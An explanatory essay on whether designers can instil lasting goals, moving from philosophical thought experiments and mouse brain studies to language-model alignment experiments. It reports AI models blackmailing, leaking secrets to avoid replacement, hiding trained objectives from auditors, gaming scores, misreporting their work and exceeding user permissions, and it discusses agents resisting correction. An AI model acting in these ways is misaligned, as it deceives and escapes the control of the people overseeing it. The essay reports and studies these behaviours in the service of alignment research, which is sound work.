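One reply he considers is that AIs may change faster, but he thinks culture also changes human values fairly quickly, and he doesn't see why clock time should matter. The other is that human desires are less pliable, but he answers that culture makes them quite pliable. He also doubts that a designer's influence must all come early, since people may have a long period in which to respond to how AIs behave and reward them accordingly.

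A reader replied that good things survive when people who value them deliberately create others who do too. Intelligent changes to a car engine's blueprint may improve it, while random changes will almost certainly ruin it. Designed and random changes do differ, but human values change only partly by design. Parents and preachers try to steer children, yet nobody planned the fall in Hutterite births. Hanson's comparison also doesn't show that drift is harmless, because someone could accept the comparison and start worrying about their great-grandchildren's values. But it does make it hard to demand permanence from a designed agent while accepting change in one's own family.

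Carlsmith argues that someone who insisted on exactly matching values could trust only themselves, and only at the present moment, because a person's own values may shift slightly after reading a book, falling in love or even having indigestion. He does not attribute this insistence on an exact match to Yudkowsky, and he thinks part of the problem comes from imagining an agent with complete power over the future. People with different values live together partly because checks and balances prevent any of them from having such power.

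How long a goal needs to last therefore depends on whether anyone can still correct the recipient. If each person has a 1 per cent chance per year of losing the goal and the god leaves them alone for fifty years, 61 per cent will still have it. If the god instead returns every five years and restores the goal in those who have lost it, about 95 per cent will have it at the start of each visit. Barnett's god could tolerate that much drift if it were willing to keep coming back, although it would need to recognise the people who were only pretending to have the goal. Dennett's sleeper can't wake up to correct the robot for four hundred years. At the same rate of loss, the robot would by then have less than a 2 per cent chance of still wanting to protect the capsule.

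## What a designer who understood the mind could do

Barnett's *Trying to align humans with inclusive genetic fitness* imagines a god that can rewire brains and rewrite genomes but doesn't know which changes would help. If the god learned exactly how a human brain produces its goals, several of its difficulties would disappear, but it would still have to decide what it wanted people to care about.

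### What knowledge adds to power

A designer with unlimited power but no knowledge can only use trial and error. Suppose that rewriting the right twenty letters of DNA would produce a person devoted to fitness. The human genome has about three billion letters, so there are more than 10^170 ways to choose and rewrite twenty of them. If the designer knew which twenty positions mattered but not which letters to put there, it would have about 1.1 trillion combinations to try. With ten billion people in each generation, trying them all would take 110 generations, or a little under 3,000 years, while a designer that also knew the letters would need only one embryo.

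The twenty letters are invented, and perhaps no small set of changes would work. The search also requires the god to recognise a success, which it can't do while motives are hidden from it. Knowing how brains produce goals would help with this and with some of the god's other problems.

| Obstacle | Would knowledge of the brain remove it? |
| --- | --- |
| The god cannot see people's motives | Yes |
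| People want other things before they understand fitness | Yes, if the god can edit an adult brain |
| The goal may change later | Only if the god can also predict what the person will experience and think |
| Children do not inherit an edit to a parent's brain | No, so the god must edit every child or know what to write in the genome |
| The god has to define its target | No |

If the god could read motives, it could breed from people who cared about fitness rather than people who were fond of babies. It could also identify people who passed every test by carefully pretending to care.

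Genes have to shape a brain before it contains any concept of fitness. The god could avoid this limit by editing adult brains. It could wait until a student understood Hamilton's rule, then find the concept of fitness in her brain, attach value to it and weaken whatever competed with it.

Predicting a mind is harder than reading one. Even with a complete map of a woman's brain today, the god could not know what she will think in ten years, because that depends on whom she meets and what she reads. The god would also have to choose the target. For example, the god might learn from the map that her idea of a descendant leaves out children made of silicon, but would still have to decide whether to change that idea.

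### Two designers who succeed

In his 1995 book *Autonomous Agents*, the philosopher Alfred Mele imagines designers who know much more than Barnett's god. Ann and Beth are equally talented philosophers. Ann works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and enjoys nearly all of it. Beth has thought carefully about her life and values many things above philosophy. Their dean wants Beth to be like Ann. When persuasion fails, he secretly hires psychologists to find out what drives Ann, and they conclude that it is her unusual ranking of values. Brainwashers then give Beth the same ranking and remove the values that compete with it. Beth now loves her work, and on reflection she approves of her new way of life as fully as Ann approves of hers.

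This would satisfy Barnett's test for a terminal goal. The dean's helpers know which values produce Ann's behaviour, how to write them into another brain and how to erase the old ones. Because they can copy Ann, whose values already survive reflection, they don't have to define an industrious philosopher or work out which values would last. Barnett's god may have nobody to copy, since it isn't clear that any human puts inclusive fitness first. The dean could still have picked the wrong target. If he wanted good philosophy, Ann's values may lead both her and the recipient to publish too much.

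Mele's other designer, in his 2006 book *Free Will and Luck*, is a goddess called Diana. She lives in a deterministic universe, where the state of the world at one time and the laws of nature fix everything that happens afterwards. She wants a certain event to happen in thirty years, so she assembles a zygote, a fertilised egg, inside a woman. Diana has deduced that it will grow into a man, Ernie, who will decide after rational deliberation to perform the act that brings the event about.

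Diana knows the complete state of the universe and all its laws, and she can calculate thirty years ahead. This is far more than knowing how brains work, because Ernie's decision will also depend on his teachers, his friends and perhaps the weather that day. But she asks less of Ernie than Barnett's god asks of people, because she wants only one act and he may do it for any reason. If she wants him to pay for his nephew's operation, he might do it because he loves the boy or because he once promised his sister. Diana could presumably use the same knowledge to find a zygote that would grow into a lifelong fitness maximiser, if any zygote would.

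Mele wrote these cases to study freedom, responsibility and autonomy, not to find out whether a designer could instil a goal. The first premise of the zygote argument is that, because of how Diana made him, Ernie is neither free nor morally responsible. The second is that, in a deterministic universe, his zygote doesn't differ from an ordinary one in any way that matters for freedom or responsibility. The conclusion is that determinism rules out both for everyone. Philosophers who resist this conclusion mostly argue about Ernie's responsibility and don't question Diana's powers. Mele uses the story of Ann and Beth to ask whether a person's autonomy depends only on what her mind is like now, or also on how it came to be that way. He thinks the history matters, because the two women now have matching values but only Ann seems to have acquired hers autonomously.

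Mele's cases make it harder to claim that a value instilled from outside could never be terminal, since Beth loves philosophy for its own sake and her story has no obvious contradiction. But the cases are not evidence that anyone could do what the dean's brainwashers did, because Mele stipulates that the brainwashing worked.

### Switching parental care on and off in mice

Real experimenters know much less than Diana, but they can change how an animal treats the young of its species. Male mice that have never mated usually attack pups, while virgin females usually care for them. *Galanin neurons in the medial preoptic area govern parental behavior* (Wu, Autry and colleagues, 2014) reports that males still attacked pups up to 12 days after mating. At 17 to 20 days, just before their own pups were due, none attacked and half cared for the pups, and by 25 to 27 days all of them cared for the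 pups.

Wu and colleagues then looked for the brain cells involved and found a likely group in the medial preoptic area, part of the hypothalamus. These cells produce a signalling molecule called galanin. To test whether parental care depended on them, the team used a virus that made the cells produce a toxin, which killed about 60 per cent of them on average. Virgin females that lost more than half of the cells largely stopped caring for pups, and many attacked them. Among males with similar losses, 2 out of 14 cared for pups three weeks after mating, compared with 9 out of 12 littermates that kept their cells.

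In another experiment, a different virus made the cells respond to blue light, which an optical fibre delivered whenever a virgin male touched a pup with his snout. Six males attacked in 18 of 19 trials without the light. With it, they attacked in only 2 of 18 and groomed the pups at length.

The light made them groom the pups but produced no other parental behaviour, such as building a nest or carrying pups back to it. In males that were already fathers, the extra grooming left less time for crouching over the pups. The light also made males less aggressive toward each other and more active in general.

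Kohl, Babayan and colleagues (2018), in *Functional circuit architecture underlying parental behaviour*, traced some of these effects to separate pathways. The galanin cells form largely distinct groups that send signals to different parts of the brain. The researchers stimulated three of these pathways one at a time. They measured how keen a mouse was to reach pups by counting how often it climbed over a barrier in its way.

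| Where the pathway leads | Treatment of pups | Climbing the barrier | Treatment of adult mice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Periaqueductal grey | More grooming, and fewer attacks by virgin males | No change | No change |
| Ventral tegmental area | No change | More often | No change |
| Medial amygdala | No change | No change | Males fought less, and females investigated male intruders less |

Silencing the first two pathways in virgin females had the opposite effects, reducing grooming in one case and climbing in the other. Silencing the pathway to the medial amygdala made no clear difference.

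In the barrier test, stimulating the pathway to the ventral tegmental area, a region involved in motivation, made virgin male mice climb over to the pups more often, but they still attacked the pups when they got there. A designer who measured only how often the mice approached pups might have wrongly concluded that the stimulation had made them care about the pups.

More recent reviews describe a similar arrangement. *Neural basis for behavioral plasticity during the parental life-stage transition in mice* emphasises the preoptic area's central role in care by both mothers and fathers. *Neuroendocrine Regulation and Neural Circuitry of Parenthood* describes proposed routes from this area to the brain's reward regions, which would motivate parents to respond to young, and separate routes for the movements used to care for them.

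These results fall far short of giving an animal an abstract goal. The experimenters turned on a circuit that evolution had already built and that most males use after mating. There is no reason to think people have an unused circuit for inclusive fitness. The males' circuit also responds to pups regardless of who their parents are. A virgin male has no pups of his own, so in the wild he would often be grooming a rival's, which would do little or nothing for his inclusive fitness.

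It is also unclear what the mice wanted. A male that grooms a pup when the light comes on may want the pup to do well, or he may only have an urge to groom. If he wanted it to do well, he would probably look for other ways to help when grooming wasn't enough.

### Byrnes's plan for a learned concept

A designer who wants to instil an abstract goal probably has to work with concepts the brain has learned. Steven Byrnes, whose account of imprinting relies on inborn circuits, also has a plan to attach value directly to a learned concept. He intends it for a possible future AI that learns much as a brain does, but he introduces it with a human example.

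Imagine that the person you admire most tells you, at an impressionable age, that the moon is wonderful, and you come to feel the same way. You might collect pictures of the moon, apply to become an astronaut and try to stop a villain who planned to blow it up. In Byrnes's simplified picture, the cortex produces thoughts and another part of the brain, roughly the basal ganglia, gives each thought a positive or negative value. The value of a thought is approximately a weighted average of the values of the concepts in it:

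*value of a thought = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + …,*

where each v is the value of a concept and each w is its share of the thought. Suppose the moon is worth 10 to you, a cat 2 and a poster 1. If the picture makes up 60 per cent of the thought and the poster 40 per cent, buying a moon poster is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 1 = 6.4, while buying a cat poster is worth 1.6. Changing the value of one concept therefore affects every plan that includes it.

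Byrnes would let the AI learn from human language until it had a concept such as "human flourishing". The designer would then find the activity in the AI's network for this concept, give it a very high value and perhaps set the value of everything else to zero. An intelligent agent might notice that it is odd to value a concept. Byrnes answers that the agent's reasons for acting have to end somewhere, in something that simply seems good to it.

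He calls the plan mediocre. He has no strong reason to believe that it would work or that it wouldn't, and he lists many ways it could go wrong:

- The designer might find the wrong concept. Activity that appears whenever someone in a video says "human flourishing" might represent a person saying those words.
- An agent that valued only one thing might neglect to charge its batteries. It would probably need to value useful habits too, and on reflection it might come to prefer the habits to the original goal.
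- The concept might break up as the agent learned more. The designer would have no control over which piece the agent went on valuing.
- The designer has to act after the AI has learned the concept but before it is able and willing to resist.

A commenter pointed out that a badly aimed value can also lead an agent to resist correction. Someone who wants to protect the moon, but thinks it is a paper circle on the ceiling, will judge any correction by how well it protects the circle. The real moon is much harder to protect, so accepting the correction looks like a bad choice. Byrnes accepted that a designer might attach value to the wrong concept in an AI, but he doubted that this has a real human equivalent, because he would not call one person's motivations right and another's wrong.

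Inclusive fitness looks like a poor candidate for this treatment. Byrnes wants a concept that the agent grasps as a single unit and can match against real situations. He chose human flourishing over coherent extrapolated volition (people's idealised wishes) because the latter mostly reminds him of philosophical blog posts. A student may similarly associate inclusive fitness with lectures, equations and Hamilton's name. If the god made her love the concept, she might become a devoted evolutionary biologist and have no children. If it raised the values of "my child" and "my niece" instead, she would have separate affections for particular people, roughly as she did before.

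The edit might also wear off in a human. In a new version of *Intro to Brain-Like AGI Safety*, Byrnes traces all human motivation to inborn mechanisms in the hypothalamus and brainstem. These mechanisms keep adjusting what people value, as when a child feels sick from eating too many sweets and stops liking them. Byrnes's plan deliberately leaves out this continuing adjustment, but a woman with a newly installed love of fitness would still have the inborn mechanisms. The god would have to change them as well, or return regularly to repair the edit. Byrnes now spends more of his time on giving an AI humanlike social drives, the subject of *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*.

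### If a superintelligence could rewire people

Some people expect that a designer with the necessary knowledge will exist. One forum writer argues that an AI far more intelligent than people would soon make human values easy to change, because it could tailor its persuasion to each person, design drugs for every human drive, alter genomes and work out how the brain represents particular things. The writer notes that one small set of neurons represents the Golden Gate Bridge and another represents the actress Jennifer Aniston, and thinks a little wiring could make you a fan of either.

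This is a forecast, and the writer gives no example of anyone becoming a fan this way. It seems plausible that a much more intelligent designer could manage it, because people are physical systems and some already admire bridges. Making someone put inclusive fitness above everything else, and keep doing so, would be much harder.

The writer's main concern is with an AI that wants whatever humans want. If it can also change what humans want, its target moves whenever it acts. People might approve of each small change and still end up with values that their ancestors would have rejected completely. The writer puts the chance of something like this at roughly 50 per cent. A commenter replied that such an intelligent AI would foresee the problem and act to prevent it, for example by curing diseases, preventing people from building other such AIs and then switching itself off.

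The reply shows that the AI would have options, but it would still need a standard for choosing between them, and it could not rely on what people said afterwards. Beth approves of her new life because the brainwashers gave her the values by which she judges it, so the dean cannot learn from her approval whether he chose well. Asking recipients whether they are satisfied is less informative the more thoroughly a designer can rewrite their values.

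### Designers who understand less than their recipients

In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer imagines the reverse case, in which ants have somehow made humans serve the ants' interests as the ants understand them. He assumes the method works and asks what the ants would get out of it, answering with seven short imaginary memoirs by the humans.

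In the first scenario, the humans build bridges for their colony and spear anteaters, and find this deeply satisfying. Then a disease kills the ants, and the humans can't help because they have never studied anything beyond their tasks. In the second scenario, the humans have more freedom and seek as much of this satisfaction as possible. They breed anteaters on enormous farms and release them beside the colonies to spear them. The ants would hate this if they understood it, but they can't grasp the idea of an anteater farm even after the event.

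The ants could limit what humans may do, but this also prevents the humans from helping. Humans who may only give information can tell the ants where to find food, but can't explain a fungus to them. If they may take only actions that an ant would recognise, they can lead an infected ant away from the colony but can't use an antifungal. In another memoir, the humans may do anything except alter the ant hill or move the ants. They fill other planets with laboratories devoted to the ants' safety, while the ants can never leave Earth.

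In the last memoir, a council of humans tries to work out what ants would want if they understood what humans understand. It decides to send some ants travelling at close to the speed of light so that they can watch other colonies develop at high speed. Conitzer doubts that the question has an answer, because an ant that understood such things would no longer be much like an ant. If the council gave up on the question and maximised the ants' pleasure minus their pain, it would be acting on its own view of what is good for ants.

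Conitzer's ants, unlike Barnett's god, instil the goal they have in mind, but they suffer because they can't foresee what more intelligent creatures will do with it. A designer that understood more than its recipients would largely avoid this problem. It would think of anteater farms before giving anyone a love of spearing anteaters, and it could allow an antifungal because it would know what one was. Barnett's god is between the ants and such a designer. It could understand frozen embryos if someone explained them, but it might not have thought of them when it set the goal.

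The ants' position is extreme, and Conitzer considers whether people would really be so far behind a superintelligent AI. If the gap were small, people could follow the AI's explanations with enough time and help, and could still contribute usefully to decisions. He doubts that people can understand everything important, and mentions that physicists still have no good intuitive understanding of quantum mechanics after a century.

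Barnett also suggests that if there are objective facts about right and wrong, a less intelligent designer might feel safer leaving the choice of goal to the recipient, because the recipient would be more likely to discover them. This would not reassure a designer who wanted the goal to be inclusive fitness. Barnett says that inclusive fitness does not seem to be a moral imperative, so a more intelligent recipient would have no obvious reason to arrive at it unaided.

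## Instilling chosen goals in language models

Like Barnett's god, the developers of large language models have much more power over the recipient than knowledge of its mind. A language model is a program that predicts text using billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. The developers also have several tools the god lacks, and researchers have begun to measure what these tools can do.

### How training differs from selection

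Developers first train a model to predict an enormous amount of text, a stage called pretraining. They then fine-tune it on much smaller sets of examples, or use reinforcement learning, so that it behaves like a helpful assistant. Both stages rely on gradient descent, which changes each parameter θ by the rule

*new θ = θ − η × ∂L/∂θ.*

L is the loss, which measures how far the model's outputs are from the ones the developer asked for. The term ∂L/∂θ is the rate at which the loss would rise if the parameter θ rose slightly, and η sets the size of the step. A computer calculates the step for every parameter after each batch of examples. Natural selection, by contrast, depends on a useful mutation arising and its carriers then having more children than others.

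Quintin Pope, who has written several criticisms of the comparison with evolution, thinks control is a more fundamental difference than speed. Evolution gave people fairly simple reward circuits, and each person then learned for a lifetime from whatever happened to them. Evolution could not correct a misplaced reward or supply a missing experience during that lifetime. Developers choose the training data and which actions to reward, and they can change both as soon as they notice a problem. Barnett's god has only part of this control. It can decide what children hear and whom adults praise, but inborn circuits still determine what feels good to the children.

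In a forum discussion of Pope's argument, one participant instead compared evolution to the whole field of AI research and a single human lifetime to a training run. People don't value exactly what would maximise their brains' rewards, and they don't value fitness either, so the participant expected AIs to depart from both their training rewards and their developers' intentions. Another participant thought the departure from developers' intentions would be much smaller, because developers give feedback far more often than evolution does. Neither participant had measurements that could resolve the disagreement.

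A developer also doesn't need to teach a language model the concept behind a goal from scratch, because the model learns about fitness, honesty and kindness during pretraining, before anyone fine-tunes it to pursue a goal.

### Why having the concept is not enough

A model that has the concept of honesty won't necessarily be honest. After pretraining, it can continue a dishonest person's speech as well as an honest person's, and it could still do so if it had memorised its developer's principles. Fine-tuning has to connect the right concept to the model's behaviour, but it may connect a different one.

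A small invented example shows how. Suppose a model rates possible answers by the formula

*score = h × (1 if the answer is honest) + p × (1 if the answer is welcome),*

and always gives the answer with the highest score. The developer trains it on answers that are both honest and welcome, all of which should score 1. Because the two features always occur together, gradient descent changes h and p by the same amount until they add up to 1. If the model starts with p = 0.8 and h = 0, it ends with p = 0.9 and h = 0.1. It now scores perfectly in training, so training has nothing left to correct. But a welcome lie scores 0.9 and an unwelcome truth only 0.1.

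Selection similarly favored the aversion to contraception over a real concern for fitness, because the aversion was more common to begin with. The developer can solve this problem by adding unwelcome truths that should score 1 and welcome lies that should score 0. Only h = 1 and p = 0 then fit all the examples. Barnett's god might need many generations for each such test, while a developer can write thousands of examples in a day, but both have to think of the right situations to test.

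The developer could instead change the starting point. A model that starts with h = 0.8 and p = 0 ends with h = 0.9 and p = 0.1 after the same training.

### Explaining the values first

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) tried this second approach in *Model Spec Midtraining*. They trained two copies of Llama 3.1-8B, a small model that had only been pretrained, on different sets of documents about how it should behave and why. Both sets endorsed the same tastes in cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie, but one explained them by a preference for affordable things and the other by a preference for American things. The researchers then fine-tuned both copies on identical conversations about cheese.

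Afterwards, the first copy tended to choose cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, and the second took more pro-American political positions. Copies trained on the documents but not the cheese conversations showed the chosen values less strongly. The researchers, who were far more capable than the small model, had therefore decided in advance which value it would learn from ambiguous examples. The preferences extended to subjects that the fine-tuning never mentioned, so each copy seems to have acquired a disposition and not just a trained response. The experiment did not test whether either copy held its value for its own sake.

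Li and colleagues also tested two larger models on a more serious problem, in which the model handles a company's email, discovers that the company may replace it, and can prevent this by leaking secrets or endangering an employee. Training on documents that explain the intended values, followed by fine-tuning on simple conversations, cut the rate of harmful actions from 68 to 5 per cent in one model and from 54 to 7 per cent in the other. Fine-tuning on conversations that included the model's reasoning, without the documents, left the rates at 48 and 14 per cent. But with much more of this fine-tuning, one of the models did about as well without the documents.

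Explanations also made rules harder to misuse. When the documents contained only rules, one model misused its safety policies to justify harmful actions 20 per cent of the time. Adding more detailed rules reduced this to 12 per cent, and explaining the values behind the rules reduced it to 2 per cent.

### Teaching Claude its principles

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values Anthropic intends its Claude models to have. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) report what happened when they used this document in training. They measured how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in fictional situations that gave it a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

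| Additional training | Amount of text, in tokens (words or parts of words) | Rate of misbehaviour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | None | 22% |
| Examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar examples, with more ethical reasoning | About 30 million | About 3% |
| A larger set of examples with ethical reasoning | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to people who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

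The examples in the second row show the right action in situations very similar to the test, but they helped much less than examples that also explained the action. The advice in the last row worked best for its size, although in those conversations a person faces the dilemma and the AI only advises. Claude rewrote each piece of advice to fit the constitution more closely, and without that step the rate was 19 per cent.

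Barnett's imaginary society also gives children reasons for its creed. People may be easier to argue out of a value that they hold for reasons, but Kutasov and colleagues did not test whether this is true of Claude.

In another experiment, researchers trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs. Its blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent, even though the stories were not about blackmail. Models that remembered the constitution better also tended to behave better, which suggests that they had not simply memorised it. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning, but that training rewarded harmless behaviour, so it was a fairly weak test of whether the values would last.

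The values also seem to belong partly to a character called Claude. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the story had another name. Models trained on the constitution also answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think. These values look more like a broad disposition than a terminal goal, because a terminal goal should not depend so much on a name.

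In Claude's training, neither the designer nor the agent is clearly more capable. Anthropic's researchers chose the principles and controlled the training, but Claude wrote much of the training data. Askell and colleagues list several Claude models among the authors in Claude's constitution.

### When the stories made little difference

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) describes a less successful attempt. OpenAI trained one copy of a model on 230,000 documents about AIs that choose well in fictional situations, and another on 230,000 documents about AIs that choose badly in them. A third copy was trained on neither set. OpenAI then gave all three reasoning training in mathematics and coding, but no safety training.

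On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the copy that had read about good AIs did best and the copy that had read about bad AIs did worst. In more realistic conversations, both did at least as well as the third copy, and neither was consistently better than the other. In tasks where the models acted with tools, all three did about equally well on average. On one test of concern for people's long-term well-being, the copy that had read about bad AIs did better than the one that had read about good AIs.

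The designers were again more capable than the model, which was fairly small, but they changed its behaviour only in cases similar to the training examples. The lack of fine-tuning may explain much of the difference from Anthropic's results. Li and colleagues likewise found that documents and demonstrations worked much better together than either did alone. The documents may mainly teach the model a concept of good conduct, which further training then has to connect to its behaviour. OpenAI also suggests that using different documents, using more of them, or training on them earlier might work better.

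Developers can start instilling values in a language model earlier than Barnett's god can in people, who have desires from birth. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), researchers taught models a constitution from the start of pretraining. These models ranked truthfulness and justice as their highest values, while the comparison models ranked learning and creativity highest. The models taught the constitution also chose better actions in moral dilemmas that the training had not covered.

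Behaviour learned early in training may also last longer. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites a finding that further fine-tuning quickly erases behaviour learned in earlier fine-tuning, while behaviour learned in pretraining is much more durable. But *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that, in models tested before fine-tuning, documents introduced later in training had changed behaviour more. A developer may therefore have to choose between a large immediate effect and a lasting one.

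### A narrow lesson that spreads

Jan Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that training a model on a narrow task can change its behaviour much more broadly. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), they fine-tuned a well-behaved model on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws, and it then began to praise dictators and recommend crimes when asked questions that had nothing to do with code. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) gives the rate of such answers as roughly 20 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 50 per cent for the newer GPT-4.1.

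Betley and colleagues also fine-tuned a model on the same code presented as material for a security course, and most of the effect disappeared, so the code alone was not enough to produce the full effect. Presumably, giving flawed code to someone who hasn't asked for it is typical of a malicious or careless writer, and the model came to write like one on other subjects too.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* supports this explanation. The researchers found a pattern of internal activity that existed before fine-tuning and accompanied the misaligned answers. When they removed this pattern throughout fine-tuning, the rate of misaligned answers fell from 27.7 per cent to zero. When they added it to a model that had never seen the flawed code, the rate rose as high as 45.4 per cent. Like the parental circuit in mice, the pattern was already present and could be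 switched on.

The result is a broad disposition that the lesson did not explicitly teach. The researchers had complete power over the model, but this did not let them predict what the lesson would do. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) found that reinforcement learning can cause the same problem and that a few hundred harmless examples can correct it. *Alignment midtraining for animals* cites other work suggesting that such corrections may not carry over beyond chat-like settings.

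*Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) lists successful repetitions with other kinds of data, including bad medical advice. It also cites the objection that training only on narrow data is unrealistic and that experimenters should mix in ordinary data. This objection limits what we can conclude from these experiments about a full training process, but a designer still has to work out what else a lesson implies.

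### Traits passed on through numbers

Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model can also pick up a trait from data that seems to have nothing to do with it. They called this subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment in four steps:

1. They told a "teacher" model that it loved cats, and asked it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
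2. They discarded any answer that contained anything except correctly formatted numbers.
3. They fine-tuned a "student" model on 10,000 of the remaining answers, without showing it the instruction about cats.
4. They asked the student questions such as what its favourite animal was.

Many students named the teacher's favourite animal much more often than before. In the original experiments, this happened when the teacher and student began as the same model. Cloud and colleagues offered a mathematical explanation. If two models start with the same parameters, training one to imitate any of the other's outputs also moves its parameters towards the other's, under suitable conditions.

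In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) varied what the teacher and student had in common. They compared each student with control students trained on numbers from a teacher without the preference. The table shows how often a student was more likely than every control to name the animal, and the typical increase in probability in those cases.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase among those students |
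| --- | --- | --- |
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial parameters, different order of pretraining text | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial parameters, same order of text | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different initial parameters and order of text | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different sizes | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Different model families | 14% | 2.5 points |

A shared starting model is therefore not necessary for transfer, but it makes a great difference. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between two other model families. One student named cats 2.0 per cent of the time before learning from a teacher of the other family that had a preference for cats, and 1.2 per cent afterwards. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that transfer between different models can occur when the teacher's answers cover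 a wide range of subjects.

In most of these experiments, the teacher was no more capable than the student. A more intelligent teacher from another model family would probably do worse than an identical copy of the student, because this method depends on the teacher's similarity to the student rather than on its understanding.

The trait can also be shallow, depending heavily on the opening instruction used in training. Nief and colleagues trained a student model on numbers from a teacher model that favoured wolves, with an opening instruction that called the student Qwen. Before training, the student named wolves in 8.9 per cent of answers. After training under one setting, it did so in 50.4 per cent of answers when given the same instruction, but in only 19.9 per cent when the instruction called it ChatGPT and 12.9 per cent when there was no instruction.

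Nief and colleagues believe that the effect depends on LoRA, a method that trains a small addition to a model and leaves its original parameters unchanged. The effect disappeared when they trained all the parameters. Tang and colleagues did find it when they trained all the parameters of a much smaller model, so the disagreement may partly come from differences in models and settings.

*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) raises a more basic doubt, which is that the usual experiments can't show whether a student has acquired the teacher's preference or only the concept that the teacher favours. A student that has only become more likely to mention owls might name them as its favourite animal without preferring them. Its answers are therefore only weak evidence that it has acquired the preference.

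### Hidden behaviours and those who look for them

A designer can also instil a trait and then train the recipient to hide it. Samuel Marks and colleagues did something similar in 2025. According to *Spilling the Beans* (2025), they trained a misaligned model using a reward model (a program that scores answers) with flaws that the misaligned model could exploit. They then used this misaligned model to test methods of uncovering hidden objectives.

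*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) extended this approach to 14 behaviours, including flattery, secret loyalty to a country and opposition to AI regulation. For half of the 56 models, the researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B on 3,000 conversations in which a version of Claude Sonnet acted out the behaviour, along with 3,000 ordinary ones. Claude was probably the more capable model, so this is a fairly clear case of a stronger model giving traits to a weaker one. The researchers trained the other half on 40,000 documents describing the behaviour.

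Every model showed the behaviour it was trained to have more than an untrained model did. At first, many admitted the behaviour when asked, so the researchers also trained them not to. An investigating AI then questioned each model and made ten guesses about what was wrong with it. One of the guesses was right in 35.5 per cent of investigations using ordinary conversation. This rose to 58.0 per cent with the investigator's best tool, which used another model to write varied texts for the tested model to continue.

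Tools for reading the models' internal activity helped less. They raised the success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the easier models that had learned from documents, and made almost no difference on those that had learned from conversations. Even an investigator with access to every parameter can therefore fail to find what was trained into a model.

Calling these behaviours terminal goals would be an overstatement. The researchers told each model that it was a fictional AI named PRISM-4 and trained it to play that part. Some of the behaviours appeared in many kinds of conversation, which makes them dispositions of the character, but nobody tested whether the models would find new ways to achieve the same ends.

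### AI systems as designers

In the experiments so far, people planned the training, even when a model wrote the examples. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) left much of the planning to AI agents. Teams of five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to correct ten faults in much less capable models with about two to seven billion parameters. The faults included deception, power seeking and agreeing with users to please them.

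Each agent, a stronger model than the one it was training, proposed a training method, tried it for about half an hour, saw the scores and tried again, for up to two days. It could not train the small model on the agent's own answers or those of any other stronger model. About three-quarters of the methods used answers that the small model itself had produced.

The researchers scored a method by how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect one it closed on each test:

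*share closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score).*

If a model's score rises from 40 to 70 out of 100, it has closed 30/60, or half, of the gap to a perfect score. The agents had to maximise the geometric mean of these shares. On two tests, shares of 0.64 and 0.25 give √(0.64 × 0.25) = 0.4, while shares of 0.9 and 0 give zero. An agent therefore gained nothing from a method that raised the model's score on one test but did not raise its score on another. When the researchers let agents optimise for a single test, the improvement did not generalise.

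For all ten faults, the leading method also improved results on a test the agents never saw. The selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. They beat the best ideas from 28 experienced researchers on all seven faults for which the researchers had made proposals, although the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results. Monitors found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting the same method to get a lucky score.

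Chen and colleagues also tested a designer slightly weaker than the model it trained. Claude Sonnet 5, which scores 156 on an index of general capability, trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 158. In about 60 hours, using some 2,400 examples, Sonnet 5 raised the early version's score on an automated audit of the ten faults to 65 per cent. The released version, which had Anthropic's full training, scores 72 per cent. This is encouraging, but the recipient had already had some training in good behaviour, and the two models are nearly equal in capability, whereas Conitzer's ants are far less capable than humans.

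The improvements carried over to unfamiliar tests and longer conversations, so they are probably changes in disposition. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. They also chose faults that existing tests can measure. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that much alignment research involves judgements that are hard to check, so AIs doing this research could make systematic errors that neither they nor people notice. The developers might then be wrongly confident that they had given a new model the right goals.

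### A model that went beyond its instructions

A new model can also show less of a disposition that its developers have tried to instil than its predecessor did. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in the company's tests. In some tests, it did not accurately report what it had done. It also tended to go beyond what users had authorised without checking with them first.

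Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had become better at finishing tasks instead of stopping early. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to get an agent to push through obstacles while staying within its permissions. Persistence and restraint are both useful, but the designer also has to get their relative strength right, as with hunger and thirst in the simulated animal.

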